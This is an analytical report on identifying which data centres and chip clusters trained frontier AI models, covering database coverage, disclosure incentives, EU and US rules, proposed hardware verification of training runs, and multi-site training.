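Outsiders know much more about where GPT-4 was trained than about the hardware that trained it. The main source is O'Brien and Fingerhut's Associated Press report, *A.I. tools fueled a 34% spike in Microsoft's water consumption* (2023). In 2020, Microsoft announced that it was developing a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs for OpenAI, but it declined to tell the AP where. In May 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, disclosed that the company had built an "advanced AI supercomputing data center" in Iowa solely for OpenAI to train GPT-4. He added that engineers in California had made the model, "but it was really made in Iowa".

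Smith spoke for the host, so his statement confirms a link between GPT-4 and Iowa and makes the evidence for the location stronger than "likely" in Pilz and colleagues' note suggests. It is still unclear whether the Iowa machine was the one from 2020, whether Microsoft had upgraded it, and how many of its chips OpenAI used. Training may also have happened elsewhere, since O'Brien and Fingerhut write that the companies turned to West Des Moines for "at least some" of their work.

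The report also contains circumstantial evidence from water use. In July 2022, a month before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, Microsoft pumped about 11.5 million gallons of water to its data centres in the area, around 6% of all the water used in the district. One would expect a large training run to need heavy cooling. But Microsoft had been building data centres there for its ordinary cloud business for more than a decade, and those also needed cooling in July. The water figures fit Smith's account but could not have established the link without it.

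Pilz and colleagues were more cautious about GPT-4's successor, GPT-4 Turbo. They noted that OpenAI had "possibly" trained it on the same machine as GPT-4, but they marked the model as having no match.

### Grok-2 and Oracle

The last of the four attributions has the weakest evidence. Pilz and colleagues state that xAI trained Grok-2 on Oracle's cloud. Citing a 2024 press article, they judged that the "Oracle OCI Supercluster H100s" entry in their dataset matched the description of the training, but they found no public report that xAI had used that particular cluster.

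The host is therefore documented, but analysts inferred the cluster from its description. If Oracle had two suitable H100 clusters and only one was in the dataset, the description could fit both. For Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, Pilz and colleagues also relied on a cluster that "appears to match the training description".

### Why a single match can mislead

Even if only one cluster passes all the tests, it may not be the right match, because other candidates may be missing from the database. Coverage in the 2025 dataset was only 10–20% overall, and Pilz and colleagues' estimates for individual chips vary widely.

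| Chips | Share of estimated production in the dataset |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 20–37% |
| AMD MI300 | 18% |
| Nvidia A100 | 8–16% |
| Google TPUs | Under 4% |
| Nvidia H800 and A800 | Under 1.5% |

Differences in coverage between hosts matter just as much. In their comparison of companies, Pilz and colleagues counted none of the roughly 200,000 H100s that AWS acquired in 2024, although elsewhere they give a coverage figure of 10% for AWS. One reason was their definition of a cluster. AWS had announced clusters of 20,000 H100s in 2023 but did not state whether each was on a single campus, so the researchers left them out.

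Suppose a developer secretly trained a model on H100s at AWS. An analyst searching the confirmed single-site clusters would not find the cluster the developer used, but might well find a single, incorrect match: another company's H100 cluster that was large enough and opened in time.

Clusters missing from the database can make a match much less likely than it appears. If five clusters could have run a job and nothing distinguishes them, each has a 20% chance of being the one the developer used. If the database lists only one of the five, that cluster's chance is still 20%, and there is an 80% chance that the developer used one the analyst cannot see.

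More evidence can raise that figure. Suppose the analyst finds a clue, such as a report of a rental deal, that would be four times as likely to appear if the developer had used the listed cluster as it would if the developer had used one of the others. The odds for the listed cluster then rise from 1:4 to 1:1, a 50% chance. A statement naming the host could also raise the chance to 50% by ruling out three of the other four clusters.

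In practice, the analyst has to estimate the number of candidates. If a database contained 10–20% of the suitable clusters, one listed candidate would suggest a total of about five to ten, and the chance that it trained the model would be about 10–20%. With the 46% coverage that Epoch AI estimates for its newer database, the total would be about two and the chance a little under half.

These figures are rough because both coverage estimates measure computing capacity, not the number of clusters. They are probably too pessimistic for the largest runs, because few clusters are big enough for those runs and companies have more reason to publicise their largest clusters than smaller ones. A developer that owns a suitable cluster is also more likely to use it than to rent a similar one.

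A company may own many clusters that could have trained a given model. When Meta announced its two 24,576-chip clusters, the trade publication The Next Platform estimated that Meta's H100 purchases for 2023 and 2024 would be enough for twenty clusters of that size. It called the estimate a thought experiment with a lot of guessing, and Meta would have needed many of the chips for other work. Still, without Meta's later statements, an analyst would have had little basis for assuming that the two announced clusters were the only candidates.

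A host with one known cluster can look easier to match than a developer with several, even when the host also has unlisted machines. Two cases in the audit may show this effect. Pilz and colleagues had several of Inflection's clusters in their dataset, but none was confirmed for Inflection-2.5, so they marked the model "No". For Grok-2, they had one Oracle cluster that fitted, and they marked it as a match. They may have had other reasons for treating the two models differently.

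### Opening dates that run late

The date test is less precise than the records suggest. Epoch AI defines a cluster as operational once its owner or a customer can run work on at least 80% of it. Owners rarely announce that date, so the record normally uses the first date on which Epoch AI can confirm the cluster was working. Pilz and colleagues expect most of their dates to be a few weeks to a few months late. Some dates may also be too early, because some owners announce a cluster before it is available.

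An analyst who took the announcement date of Meta's RoCE cluster as its opening date, and required a cluster to be open before training began, would have ruled out the machine that Meta used for Llama 3. Meta first described the cluster publicly on March 12, 2024, when training was already under way. In @Scale's *Scheduling and Sharding Considerations for Network Efficiency* (2024), published that September, Meta's engineers wrote that they had built the cluster "last year", meaning 2023, which was at least ten weeks before the announcement.

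Analysts can avoid this mistake by allowing a margin of a few months, but then more clusters qualify. In the Egret example, the analyst ruled out Oak because its recorded opening date was in September. If Oak had actually opened in July, it would have had time for the 50-day run. That would make three candidates, and the chance for each would fall from 50% to 33%.

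## Why developers and hosts seldom say, and what rules make them disclose

Analysts have to infer which machine trained most models because the companies that know gain little by saying so, and no law makes them publish it. The companies rarely explain their silence, so most accounts of their motives are guesses by outsiders.

### What each party stands to gain

Developers have reasons both to advertise their hardware and to hide it. Pilz and colleagues suggest that news of a large cluster attracts investors and public attention, while secrecy keeps competitors unsure of a company's position. xAI included Colossus in its publicity for Grok-3. OpenAI withheld the hardware and training compute of GPT-4, citing competition and safety in its 2023 technical report.

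Whether a company discloses a cluster probably depends on the cluster's size. Large cloud companies buy a large share of all AI chips, and Pilz and colleagues think these companies may benefit from publicising their biggest clusters but have no incentive to publicise smaller ones. If so, a model trained on a smaller cluster is harder to trace than one trained on one of the biggest.

A host that rents out machines also has to consider its customers, who may not want competitors to know where they train or how much they rent. This may be why Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press where it was developing OpenAI's supercomputer, though it may also have wanted to protect the site.

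A host may also keep information from the customer. The European Union's *Model Documentation Form* lets a developer enter "N/A" for the energy used in training if it lacks critical information from its compute or hardware provider. The drafters evidently expected some developers to lack full data on the machines they rent.

Chip sellers benefit more clearly from publicity. Nvidia and AMD sell to many customers, and Pilz and colleagues argue that reports of successful projects help them attract more. Google and other cloud companies install the chips they design in their own data centres, so they have less to gain. This would help explain why the 2025 dataset covers AMD's chips much better than Google's. In April 2026 Huawei publicised its chips by announcing that they had done part of the training of a DeepSeek model, which DeepSeek had not announced.

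Public supercomputing centres have fewer commercial secrets than companies, and they probably want credit for the research they support. The BigScience project, an international group of researchers, trained its language model BLOOM on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer in France, and named the machine in the model's description. Pilz and colleagues found that most published hardware costs were for public-sector machines. A company that rents time on a public machine can still choose not to disclose it, and the link between Mistral Large and Italy's Leonardo is only "likely".

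### Why Chinese owners say less

Chinese owners have had more to lose from publicity. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, American sanctions frequently followed announcements of Chinese supercomputers. Concerned about military use, the US government added the computer maker Sugon, the chip designer Phytium and several national supercomputing centres to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations on it. Pilz and colleagues think the sanctions are probably why China began to release less information about its machines. In 2022 Chinese owners stopped submitting systems to the Top500.

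The export controls that began that October gave owners another reason not to disclose their hardware. A company that names its chips may reveal that it holds some it could not legally import. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese companies may have smuggled more than 100,000 AI chips in 2024. They suggest that owners of legally imported chips may also want to avoid American scrutiny. These motives are also inferences, though the sanctions and controls are documented.

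The effect of secrecy on what outsiders know is less clear. Pilz and colleagues compared the Chinese computing capacity in their dataset with yearly totals from the market research firm IDC. The dataset covered 14% of IDC's total for 2020, 12% for 2021, 13% for 2022, 10% for 2023 and 20% for 2024. If secrecy had hidden a growing share of China's capacity, the percentage should have fallen, but it was highest in 2024.

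However, analysts may still know too little to match models to machines, even if the share of total capacity is steady. Chinese announcements often omit the type and number of chips, or give a performance figure without the number format. Some combine several campuses into one total, and others count server racks, which analysts cannot easily convert into chips. Pilz and colleagues identified two clusters belonging to the internet company Tencent but could not determine the hardware or performance of either. For ByteDance, the developer of Doubao-pro, they found about 8,000 of an estimated 310,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation.

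Researchers then withhold some of what they find. Epoch AI rounds the figures in its anonymised Chinese entries to one significant digit, so an entry of 10,000 chips could mean anywhere from 9,500 to just under 15,000. It adopted this policy after reports that coverage by American think tanks had made Chinese sources less open, and it wants to keep owners from removing the information it relies on. It may give trusted researchers the full data on request.

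Pilz and colleagues went further and removed their method for finding Chinese clusters from the paper. They explained that some Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports later lost the relevant information or contained malware. This may preserve the sources for future research, but it makes the audit's Chinese links even harder to check.

### DeepSeek's disputed chips

DeepSeek has published more about its hardware than most leading developers, yet outsiders still dispute which chips it used. It trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, according to Tom's Hardware. A Chinese company could have bought those chips legally.

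That figure covers only one training run. Pilz and colleagues recorded that DeepSeek probably also owned about 30,000 H20s, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, but left them out of their analysis because they were not sure the chips were all in one place.

Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek has also faced several investigations into whether it obtained restricted Nvidia hardware through intermediaries in Singapore. Even if it did, the V3 figure could be correct, since the company could have trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and used other chips for experiments or other models. Shipping records might show what DeepSeek received, but a critic would need evidence about the run itself, such as cluster logs, to refute the V3 figure.

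DeepSeek released a preview of the successor, V4, on April 24, 2026, and even the maker of its training chips is in dispute. Before the release, an unnamed senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained the model in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips, despite the export controls. Reuters could not learn how the official got this information.

DeepSeek's own technical report mentions both Nvidia and Huawei but doesn't establish which company's chips trained the model. EHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026) reports that the company said it had verified a method for "expert parallelism", which divides a model into specialised parts and spreads them over many chips, on both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend processors. A developer can verify that such a method works on a chip without training the released model on it. DeepSeek's documents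 can therefore mention Huawei even though Ríos and colleagues found no acknowledgement in them of Huawei training hardware.

Hours after DeepSeek previewed its two V4 models, Huawei confirmed that DeepSeek had used Huawei chips for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller model, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which cites Reuters. DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips. Quartz (2026) reported that it was unknown how the work was divided between the two makers.

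Tom's Hardware, by contrast, wrote that DeepSeek had avoided the Nvidia supply chain entirely by training V4 on Ascend chips. This goes well beyond what Huawei claimed. Huawei had a strong commercial interest in claiming the largest role it could for its chips, so its narrower claim is a reason to doubt that DeepSeek trained V4 only on Ascend chips.

The official's claim and Huawei's could both be true if DeepSeek used Nvidia chips for most of the work and Huawei chips for part of Flash. Neither claim confirms a link, because the official spoke anonymously for a government with an interest in enforcing its export controls, and Huawei sells the chips. Even if both are accurate, they identify only the chip makers, not the number of chips, the host or the cluster.

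### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest documentation duties. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, quotes the annex that lists what the documentation must cover: the computational resources used for training (for example, the number of floating-point operations), the training time, "other relevant details" of the training, and known or estimated energy consumption. The quoted passage does not mention chip type, host or location.

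A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. The notice must include information that demonstrates this. The developer could supply hardware details, but parameter and data counts might also suffice.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can sign to help them comply with the Act, is more specific. Its transparency chapter dates from July 10, 2025, according to AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*. Signatories can record what the code requires in the *Model Documentation Form*, which has one set of training fields for the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, and a vaguer set for national authorities.

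| Item | AI Office | National authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training | Days | A range, such as 1–3 months |
| Hardware use | Days of work by each type of chip | No field |
| Training compute | Two significant digits | Order of magnitude |
| Energy | Two significant digits | Two significant digits |
| Host, cluster or site | No field | No field |

With the AI Office's version, an official could estimate how many chips a developer used. The form's example is a training period of 90 days, with 400,000 days of work on Nvidia A100s and 200,000 on H100s. Dividing by 90 gives an average of about 4,400 A100s and 2,200 H100s, if both types ran throughout. The developer needs to give these figures to only one significant digit, so the true number of H100s could be between about 1,600 and 2,900. The official would know the chip type and approximate count, but not the host or cluster.

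The form also has a "Required hardware" field, where developers list the hardware that customers need to use the model. This information is for companies that want to build products on the model, and it doesn't identify the training hardware.

Few people see the answers. The Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* reproduces the code's text, under which signatories give the AI Office its part of the documentation only on request. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary for the Office's work. National authorities must go through the AI Office. Officials must protect the answers as confidential business information, and signatories need only *consider* whether to publish any of the documentation. The AI Office can request information beyond the form if it needs it. This could presumably include the name of a host or site, but it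 would also be confidential.

Erben and colleagues recommend collecting more hardware information, and collecting it earlier. Developers would notify the Commission when they commit resources to a large run, usually between a few days and two weeks before training starts. As supporting evidence, they could provide the specifications of the cluster for each training phase, including the number of chips. The Commission would then have a record of the hardware before the run began, but this is a recommendation to regulators, not a legal duty.

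U.S. Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden in October 2023 and no longer in force, came closer to identifying machines. According to Erben and colleagues, it required companies to report the existence and location of any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP/s. A cluster would need about 50,000 H100s to reach that speed with 8-bit numbers, or about 100,000 with 16-bit numbers. Colossus at 200,000 chips would have been covered, but Meta's 24,576-chip RoCE cluster would not.

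Those reports would have described clusters, not the models trained on them. Another part of the order required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models on their machines and to report the training to the Secretary of Commerce. Such a report would have linked a developer's training run to its host. Both kinds of report were for the government, not the public, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

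California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, both passed in 2025, do not appear to require developers to disclose the chips, host or site they used for training. Both laws focus on developers' safety plans and reports of serious incidents, and use training compute mainly to decide which models and developers are covered.

A developer can comply with all of these rules without publishing anything about where, or on which machine, it trained a model.

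### Checking a developer's answers

Regulators may also want to verify the hardware information they receive. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing a developer's hardware-based estimate of training compute with one based on the model's size and data. The two estimates can differ by a factor of two even when the reporting is honest, so only a large gap, such as a factor of ten, would suggest false reporting. A developer that falsified both sets of figures consistently could pass the test.

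Energy use could provide a third estimate, but only if someone measured it. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says on its page *Energy and resource efficiency* that a developer that does not know a model's energy consumption may base the figure on the computational resources used. A regulator could not use that figure as an independent check on the developer's estimate of training compute.

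Hosts could provide better evidence. Cloud companies already keep billing and maintenance records of how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and over what kind of network. Erben and colleagues write that a customer who rents tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for a suitable period has probably done a large training run. The bill gives an upper limit on the run's size, since the customer may have used some of the time for other work.

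This would be technically feasible but legally difficult for the EU, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Developers could also split a run among several cloud companies. A company that trains in its own data centres has no independent host whose records a regulator could check the company's reports against. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary version, in which developers ask their cloud companies for data to support their reports.

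### How a chip could record its work

A regulator would not have to trust the developer or the host if the chips kept reliable records of what they had computed. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed using such records to let governments verify that nobody was breaking rules on large training runs. The records would also link a model to individual chips.

A large model's parameters, or weights, do not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds and updates a slice of them. In Shavit's design, built-in software on the chip interrupts training at random moments and copies the current slice to storage. It also computes a hash, a short code that in practice only that exact slice could have produced, and saves the hash where the chip's owner cannot alter it. The timing must be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before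 each copy.

The developer keeps the copied slices and a "training transcript" containing the settings, the data in the order used, and regular saved versions of the whole model. An inspector later visits a sample of the chips and checks their serial numbers against an international register of owners. The inspector then looks for signs of tampering and reads the saved hashes. For each hash, the developer must produce the matching slice and a transcript that accounts for it.

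Repeating the entire run to verify the transcript would take as much computation as the original training, so the inspector would repeat only a few short stretches. Each would start from one saved version of the model, and the inspector would check that the result is close to the next saved version, though not identical, because chips introduce small random differences. The inspector would do this on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, to protect the developer's secrets.

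An inspector needs to find only one chip from a forbidden run. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and spreads 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP of forbidden training over a year. At full speed, this takes about 4,030 chips, or 4%. If each chip saves a hash every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of saving at least one in a month. A randomly selected chip therefore has about a 3.8% chance of carrying evidence. The chance that none of *n* randomly selected chips carries evidence is (1 − 0.038)^n, which falls to 10% at about 60 chips.

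Shavit calculated how many inspections a year would give a 90% chance of detection for forbidden runs of different sizes:

| Forbidden training, FLOP | H100s needed for a year | Inspections if the owner has 100,000 chips | Inspections if the owner has 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 (size of GPT-3) | 10 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.56 × 10^24 (size of Google's PaLM) | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
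| 1.27 × 10^26 | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

The system would thus work best for the largest runs, but it has serious gaps, most of which Shavit identified. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. Owners also use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling, and inspectors have no simple way to tell which chips should have been saving weights. The hardest problem is forgery. Other researchers had already found ways to fake earlier kinds of training record, and Shavit left finding a secure method to future work.

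These gaps remained in 2026. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that even high-end chips such as the H100 have no built-in way to keep sealed logs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that cryptographic proof of training still requires research and development. It gives a similar assessment of tamper-proof "guarantee processors", which would sit beside an AI chip and record its work.

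### What researchers have demonstrated

Researchers have made more progress on records that the training software keeps. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a system that records a compact fingerprint of the model's weights at every update, along with codes for the data used. The system signs each record and ties it to the one before, so later changes break the chain. A checker then repeats randomly chosen updates. To alter the weights without changing the fingerprint, someone would have to change many of them at once, which makes cheating easier to catch.

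The researchers tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In a reference run at the top of that range, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Llama 3.1-405B has about 200 times as many parameters, so the method still needs testing at the scale of the runs that analysts most want to trace. Its practical version also relies on the developer being unable to forge or modify the component that signs the records.

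*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a related method for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The main work runs at full speed on ordinary AI chips while the system records cryptographic commitments to the results. A customer can then have selected parts recomputed in a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that keeps the model's weights private.

Both methods concern the training steps, not where they ran. A developer could prove with a perfect record that it used certain data without revealing which chips it trained on.

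*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) recorded 23.4 hours of a GPU's activity with a coil that measures electric current from outside the chip. A statistical model learned the patterns of permitted work (idling or running finished models) and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with permitted work, it detected all 188 hidden training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

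It also raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of permitted work. If each of 100,000 chips had its own monitor with the same alarm rate, inspectors would face more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. That rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single alarm, but a large cluster would still need some way to combine signals before anyone investigated. Kimpson also found that an operator could defeat the monitor by secretly training during the initial recording of permitted work. The monitor could then miss hidden training without any sign of a fault.

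*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports a larger collection of such signals, with 1,610 recordings from 17 openly available models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Of these, 680 were attempts to deceive the system. An operator could fake the readings from a chip's own software, or replay old ones from permitted work. An external probe avoids that software, but inspectors would still need to protect the probe and its data from tampering.

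These sensors can detect that a chip was training something, but they have not identified which released model the training produced. To prove that a named model came from a particular machine, an inspector would need a trustworthy record of the training and proof that the record came from that machine's chips. Shavit's design would combine the two, but nobody has demonstrated it on a frontier training run.

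*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes site inspections, which could confirm how many chips of each type a data centre contains. It also warns that advances in distributed training may let developers combine small clusters for a large run. Inspectors who judged each site by its own size could then exempt every cluster used in the run.

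## Runs that have no single machine

Even a developer that published everything it knows about a training run might be unable to name a single cluster. Some runs use chips at several sites at once, and others have stages that can use different hardware in different places. Even a cluster that hosted a whole run may now have different chips or a different user.

### One run in several data centres

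Google reports in *Gemini* (2023) that it trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra on its TPUv4 chips "across multiple datacenters". It combined several "SuperPods" of 4,096 chips each, keeping a few small blocks of chips in each as spares. For the later Gemini 2.5 models, *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google used several pods of 8,960 TPUv5p chips, again in multiple data centres. Google gave no total, but two pods would already contain 17,920 chips.

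Google's descriptions of this hardware don't name the data centres or give the distances between them. The data centres may have been on one campus, in which case the campus definition would treat them as one cluster. Pilz and colleagues list Google DeepMind among the companies that have trained large models across several campuses, but their source is a 2023 press report.

The evidence that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, across multiple campuses is second-hand. Pilz and colleagues say OpenAI has also trained across campuses, citing a VentureBeat article about the model. ZenML, a software company, lists new approaches to training "across multiple compute clusters" in its summary of the project, but this could also describe neighbouring clusters on one campus. GPT-4.5 was not among the 25 runs in the audit.

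### How distant chips share the work

Developers divide a large run in two main ways. In model parallelism, each chip holds part of the model, and the chips pass intermediate results to one another as the data moves through the model's layers. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different portion of the data. The groups then combine the changes they calculated, and every copy makes the same update.

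Google used both methods for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, with model parallelism inside each SuperPod and data parallelism between them. The constant exchange of intermediate results therefore stayed within a SuperPod, and only the combined changes to the model had to be sent between SuperPods.

Even this can be a lot of data. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, and each site sends two bytes per parameter after every update. That is 16 trillion bits, which would take 1.6 seconds on a link carrying 10 trillion bits a second. If the computing for each update takes 10 seconds, waiting for the link would make the run 16% longer. Software can hide some of the delay by sending early results while the chips calculate the rest, as Google did for Gemini.

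Model parallelism over long distances is harder because adding bandwidth does not shorten the time a signal takes to travel. A signal in optical fibre needs about 5.6 milliseconds to travel 700 miles. If a model had 100 layers and each required one long-distance exchange in the forward pass and another in the backward pass, the chips would spend more than a second waiting while processing each batch of data.

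These runs are also synchronous, meaning all the copies update together. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, explains that a delay in one part of the system leaves the other GPUs idle. A hardware failure can cause such a delay, and failures become more frequent as a developer adds chips.

During the Gemini 2.5 run, hardware failures interrupted training several times an hour. Google's system kept training with fewer groups of chips, at about 97% of normal speed, until the failed group recovered. Each interruption delayed training by tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more if the whole run had waited for healthy machines. Because the number of chips in use changed during the run, Google could give an average or a maximum but not one exact count for the whole run.

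*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) puts the share of time spent on effective training at 93% for Gemini 2.5 and 97% for Gemini 1.0, which used fewer chips. The real gap was probably wider, because the original reports measured different things. The Gemini 1.0 figure counts only time spent on useful new steps, while the Gemini 2.5 figure counts all the time the chips were computing. About 4.5% of the steps computed in the Gemini 2.5 run were repeats, and excluding them lowers its share to about 89%.

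Google attributes the idle time in the Gemini 2.5 run to recovery from failures. It does not report how much, if at all, the distance between data centres slowed the run.

### How far multi-site training had gone by 2026

In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had linked a new data centre near Atlanta to another in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away according to GeekWire. Both belong to a family of sites called Fairwater. Microsoft says the purpose is to run one training job across a network of sites. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the network also connects Fairwater to older AI supercomputers, so a single job could use several generations of chips.

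Microsoft says it is building its facilities so far apart because large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space available at a single one. Russinovich said developers would need to train across multiple regions, but that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". This seems to conflict with Google's account of Gemini. Both could be right if Google's data centres were close together, or Russinovich may have overlooked a competitor's work.

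The announcement also came before the Wisconsin site had any working AI capacity, judging by Epoch AI's table of large data centres. It lists Atlanta at about 370,000 H100-equivalents from October 2025, and Wisconsin at zero on January 28, 2026 and 450,000 by April 16. If those estimates are right, no developer could have trained a model on both new sites before early 2026.

OpenAI has since confirmed that it trains frontier models on Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers and at Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas. It said this while describing MRC, a network protocol it has used to train several models. The statement is better evidence than a "user" label in a database, but it does not identify a model trained at either location or claim that a single run used both.

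By mid-2026, companies had built the hardware for training runs spread over hundreds of miles. But public evidence that any particular frontier model came from such a run was still weak, and Gemini remained the best-documented case of training in more than one data centre.

### Stages on different hardware

A run may also have no single machine because training has several stages. Developers first pretrain a model on a very large amount of text and other data. They may then fine-tune it on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers also use existing models to generate training data.

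These stages place different demands on hardware. Pretraining keeps thousands of chips busy with arithmetic and requires fast connections between them. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is generating attempts, which is the same kind of computation as answering customers' questions. Separate groups of chips can do this without exchanging results at every step, as long as they regularly receive the latest version of the model.

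Generating text also depends heavily on how fast a chip can read from memory. Pilz and colleagues note that Nvidia's H20 has only about one-seventh of the H100's raw computing power but performs comparably on some tasks that run a finished model. A developer could therefore pretrain on H100s and generate attempts on chips with less computing power. An analyst who judged those chips only by their H100-equivalents would underestimate their usefulness.

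The developer of Osprey, an imaginary model, pretrains it on 20,000 H100s in Ohio for 80 days, which is 1.6 million chip-days. Reinforcement learning then runs for 40 days, with 15,000 H100s in Oregon generating the model's attempts at tasks while 5,000 in Texas update the model. This adds 800,000 chip-days, so Ohio accounts for two-thirds of the total. Ohio's share of the arithmetic is probably higher, because chips that generate text spend more time waiting for memory. "Osprey was trained in Ohio" would be a reasonable summary, but it would leave out Texas and Oregon.

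Microsoft says it designed its network to divide training among its sites. It describes training as a range of workloads, including pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation, and says it can allocate them dynamically. A developer renting such a service may not always know which building handled each part.

Frontier developers rarely document which hardware ran each stage of a named model's training. Google describes the stages of Gemini 2.5 in some detail and says it increased the computation devoted to reinforcement learning. It also describes the pods used for training, but its account of reinforcement learning doesn't specify the chips or their location. Google may have used the same pods for that stage or moved the work elsewhere.

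Google trained the smaller Gemini 2.5 models by distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to reproduce a larger "teacher" model's predictions of the next token. Google's report mentions storing these predictions, so the teacher need not run on the same machine as the student or at the same time as the student's training. Whether to include the teacher's hardware depends on how broadly an analyst defines the student's run. The teacher's own training is normally a separate run, but it is harder to exclude the hardware that generated its predictions for the student.

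Other public statements are less specific. Anthropic says it trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. This could mean that it uses different chips for different models, for different stages of training one model, or for training and serving. Huawei says its chips did part of the training of DeepSeek's V4-Flash, which could mean one stage of the training or a share of the work throughout.

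### Clusters that change under one name

Colossus 1, the Memphis cluster that xAI built, shows how quickly a named machine can change. Epoch AI's table gives these capacities:

| Date | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| August 11, 2024 | 25,000 |
| September 2, 2024 | 100,000 |
| February 17, 2025 | 200,000 |
| July 22, 2025 | 280,000 |
| September 17, 2025 | 210,000 |
| November 7, 2025 | 280,000 |

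The dip in September 2025 could mean that xAI moved some chips or that analysts revised an estimate. Either way, a model trained on "Colossus" in late 2024 could use at most about half the capacity available there a year later.

Epoch AI's 20% rule for upgrades in its older cluster record would divide this history into several machines. Each entry has fields for the machine it builds on and the one that supersedes it. If the dates of the run and the versions are known, an analyst can match the run to the version that existed at the time.

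The rule still misses smaller changes. A cluster that grew from 100,000 to 115,000 identical chips would keep its entry, although a run after the expansion could use 15% more hardware. A higher threshold would also leave fewer machines in the record. With a threshold of 50%, the growth of Colossus 1 from 200,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents would not have required a new entry.

### When the user changes

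Epoch AI's June 2026 table lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, although a competitor, xAI (now SpaceXAI), built the cluster and trained its own models there. Anthropic is listed because of an agreement between the two companies. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (May 6, 2026) announced that Anthropic would get access to the cluster. According to Anthropic's announcement, the agreement covers all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, and the capacity would become available within the month.

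Both companies said the purpose was to improve capacity for Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers, so Anthropic wanted the chips to run finished models for customers. The announcements don't rule out training, but they provide no evidence that Anthropic trained a model there.

SpaceX gave more detail in its S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, SpaceX says the agreements cover capacity at both Colossus and the newer Colossus II. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while capacity increased. Either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, so the user of this capacity could change again within a few months.

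According to the same passage, SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus II, so two competing labs had access to hardware at the same site. Epoch AI also lists Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, as a user. Knowing that a model was trained at Colossus II would not be enough to determine how much of the site its developer used.

Epoch AI's table could mislead anyone studying older models because it lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 even in the rows for 2024 and 2025. The table apparently applies the current user to every date. An analyst who relied on the September 2024 row might consider Colossus 1 a candidate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models without a match in the audit, although Anthropic's agreement came 20 months after that date. The same analyst might also rule out the cluster for Grok-3, because the table doesn't list xAI as a user.

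### Four ways to define the machine

Pilz and colleagues drew each cluster's boundary around one campus as a practical compromise. The alternatives were one building, a fixed distance such as two or five miles, or no distance limit. Even campus boundaries were often unclear. In one part of the paper, they say they marked 20 entries as possibly covering several campuses and eight as probably doing so, but in another they say they excluded 36 entries for these two reasons.

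They did not repeat the audit with the other definitions. Their notes and the developers' reports are enough for a rough estimate of what would happen to the 12 runs with a confirmed or plausible cluster:

| Definition | Likely effect on the 12 matches | Estimated total out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| One building | Gemini 1.0 Ultra drops out, and most other matches need evidence about individual buildings | 11 at most |
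| One campus | Gemini 1.0 Ultra drops out if Google used several campuses | 11 or 12 |
| Fixed distance | Gemini 1.0 Ultra stays if its data centres were close enough | Probably 11 or 12 |
| Any system able to train large models | Gemini 1.0 Ultra stays, and some unmatched runs may gain a match | 12 or more |

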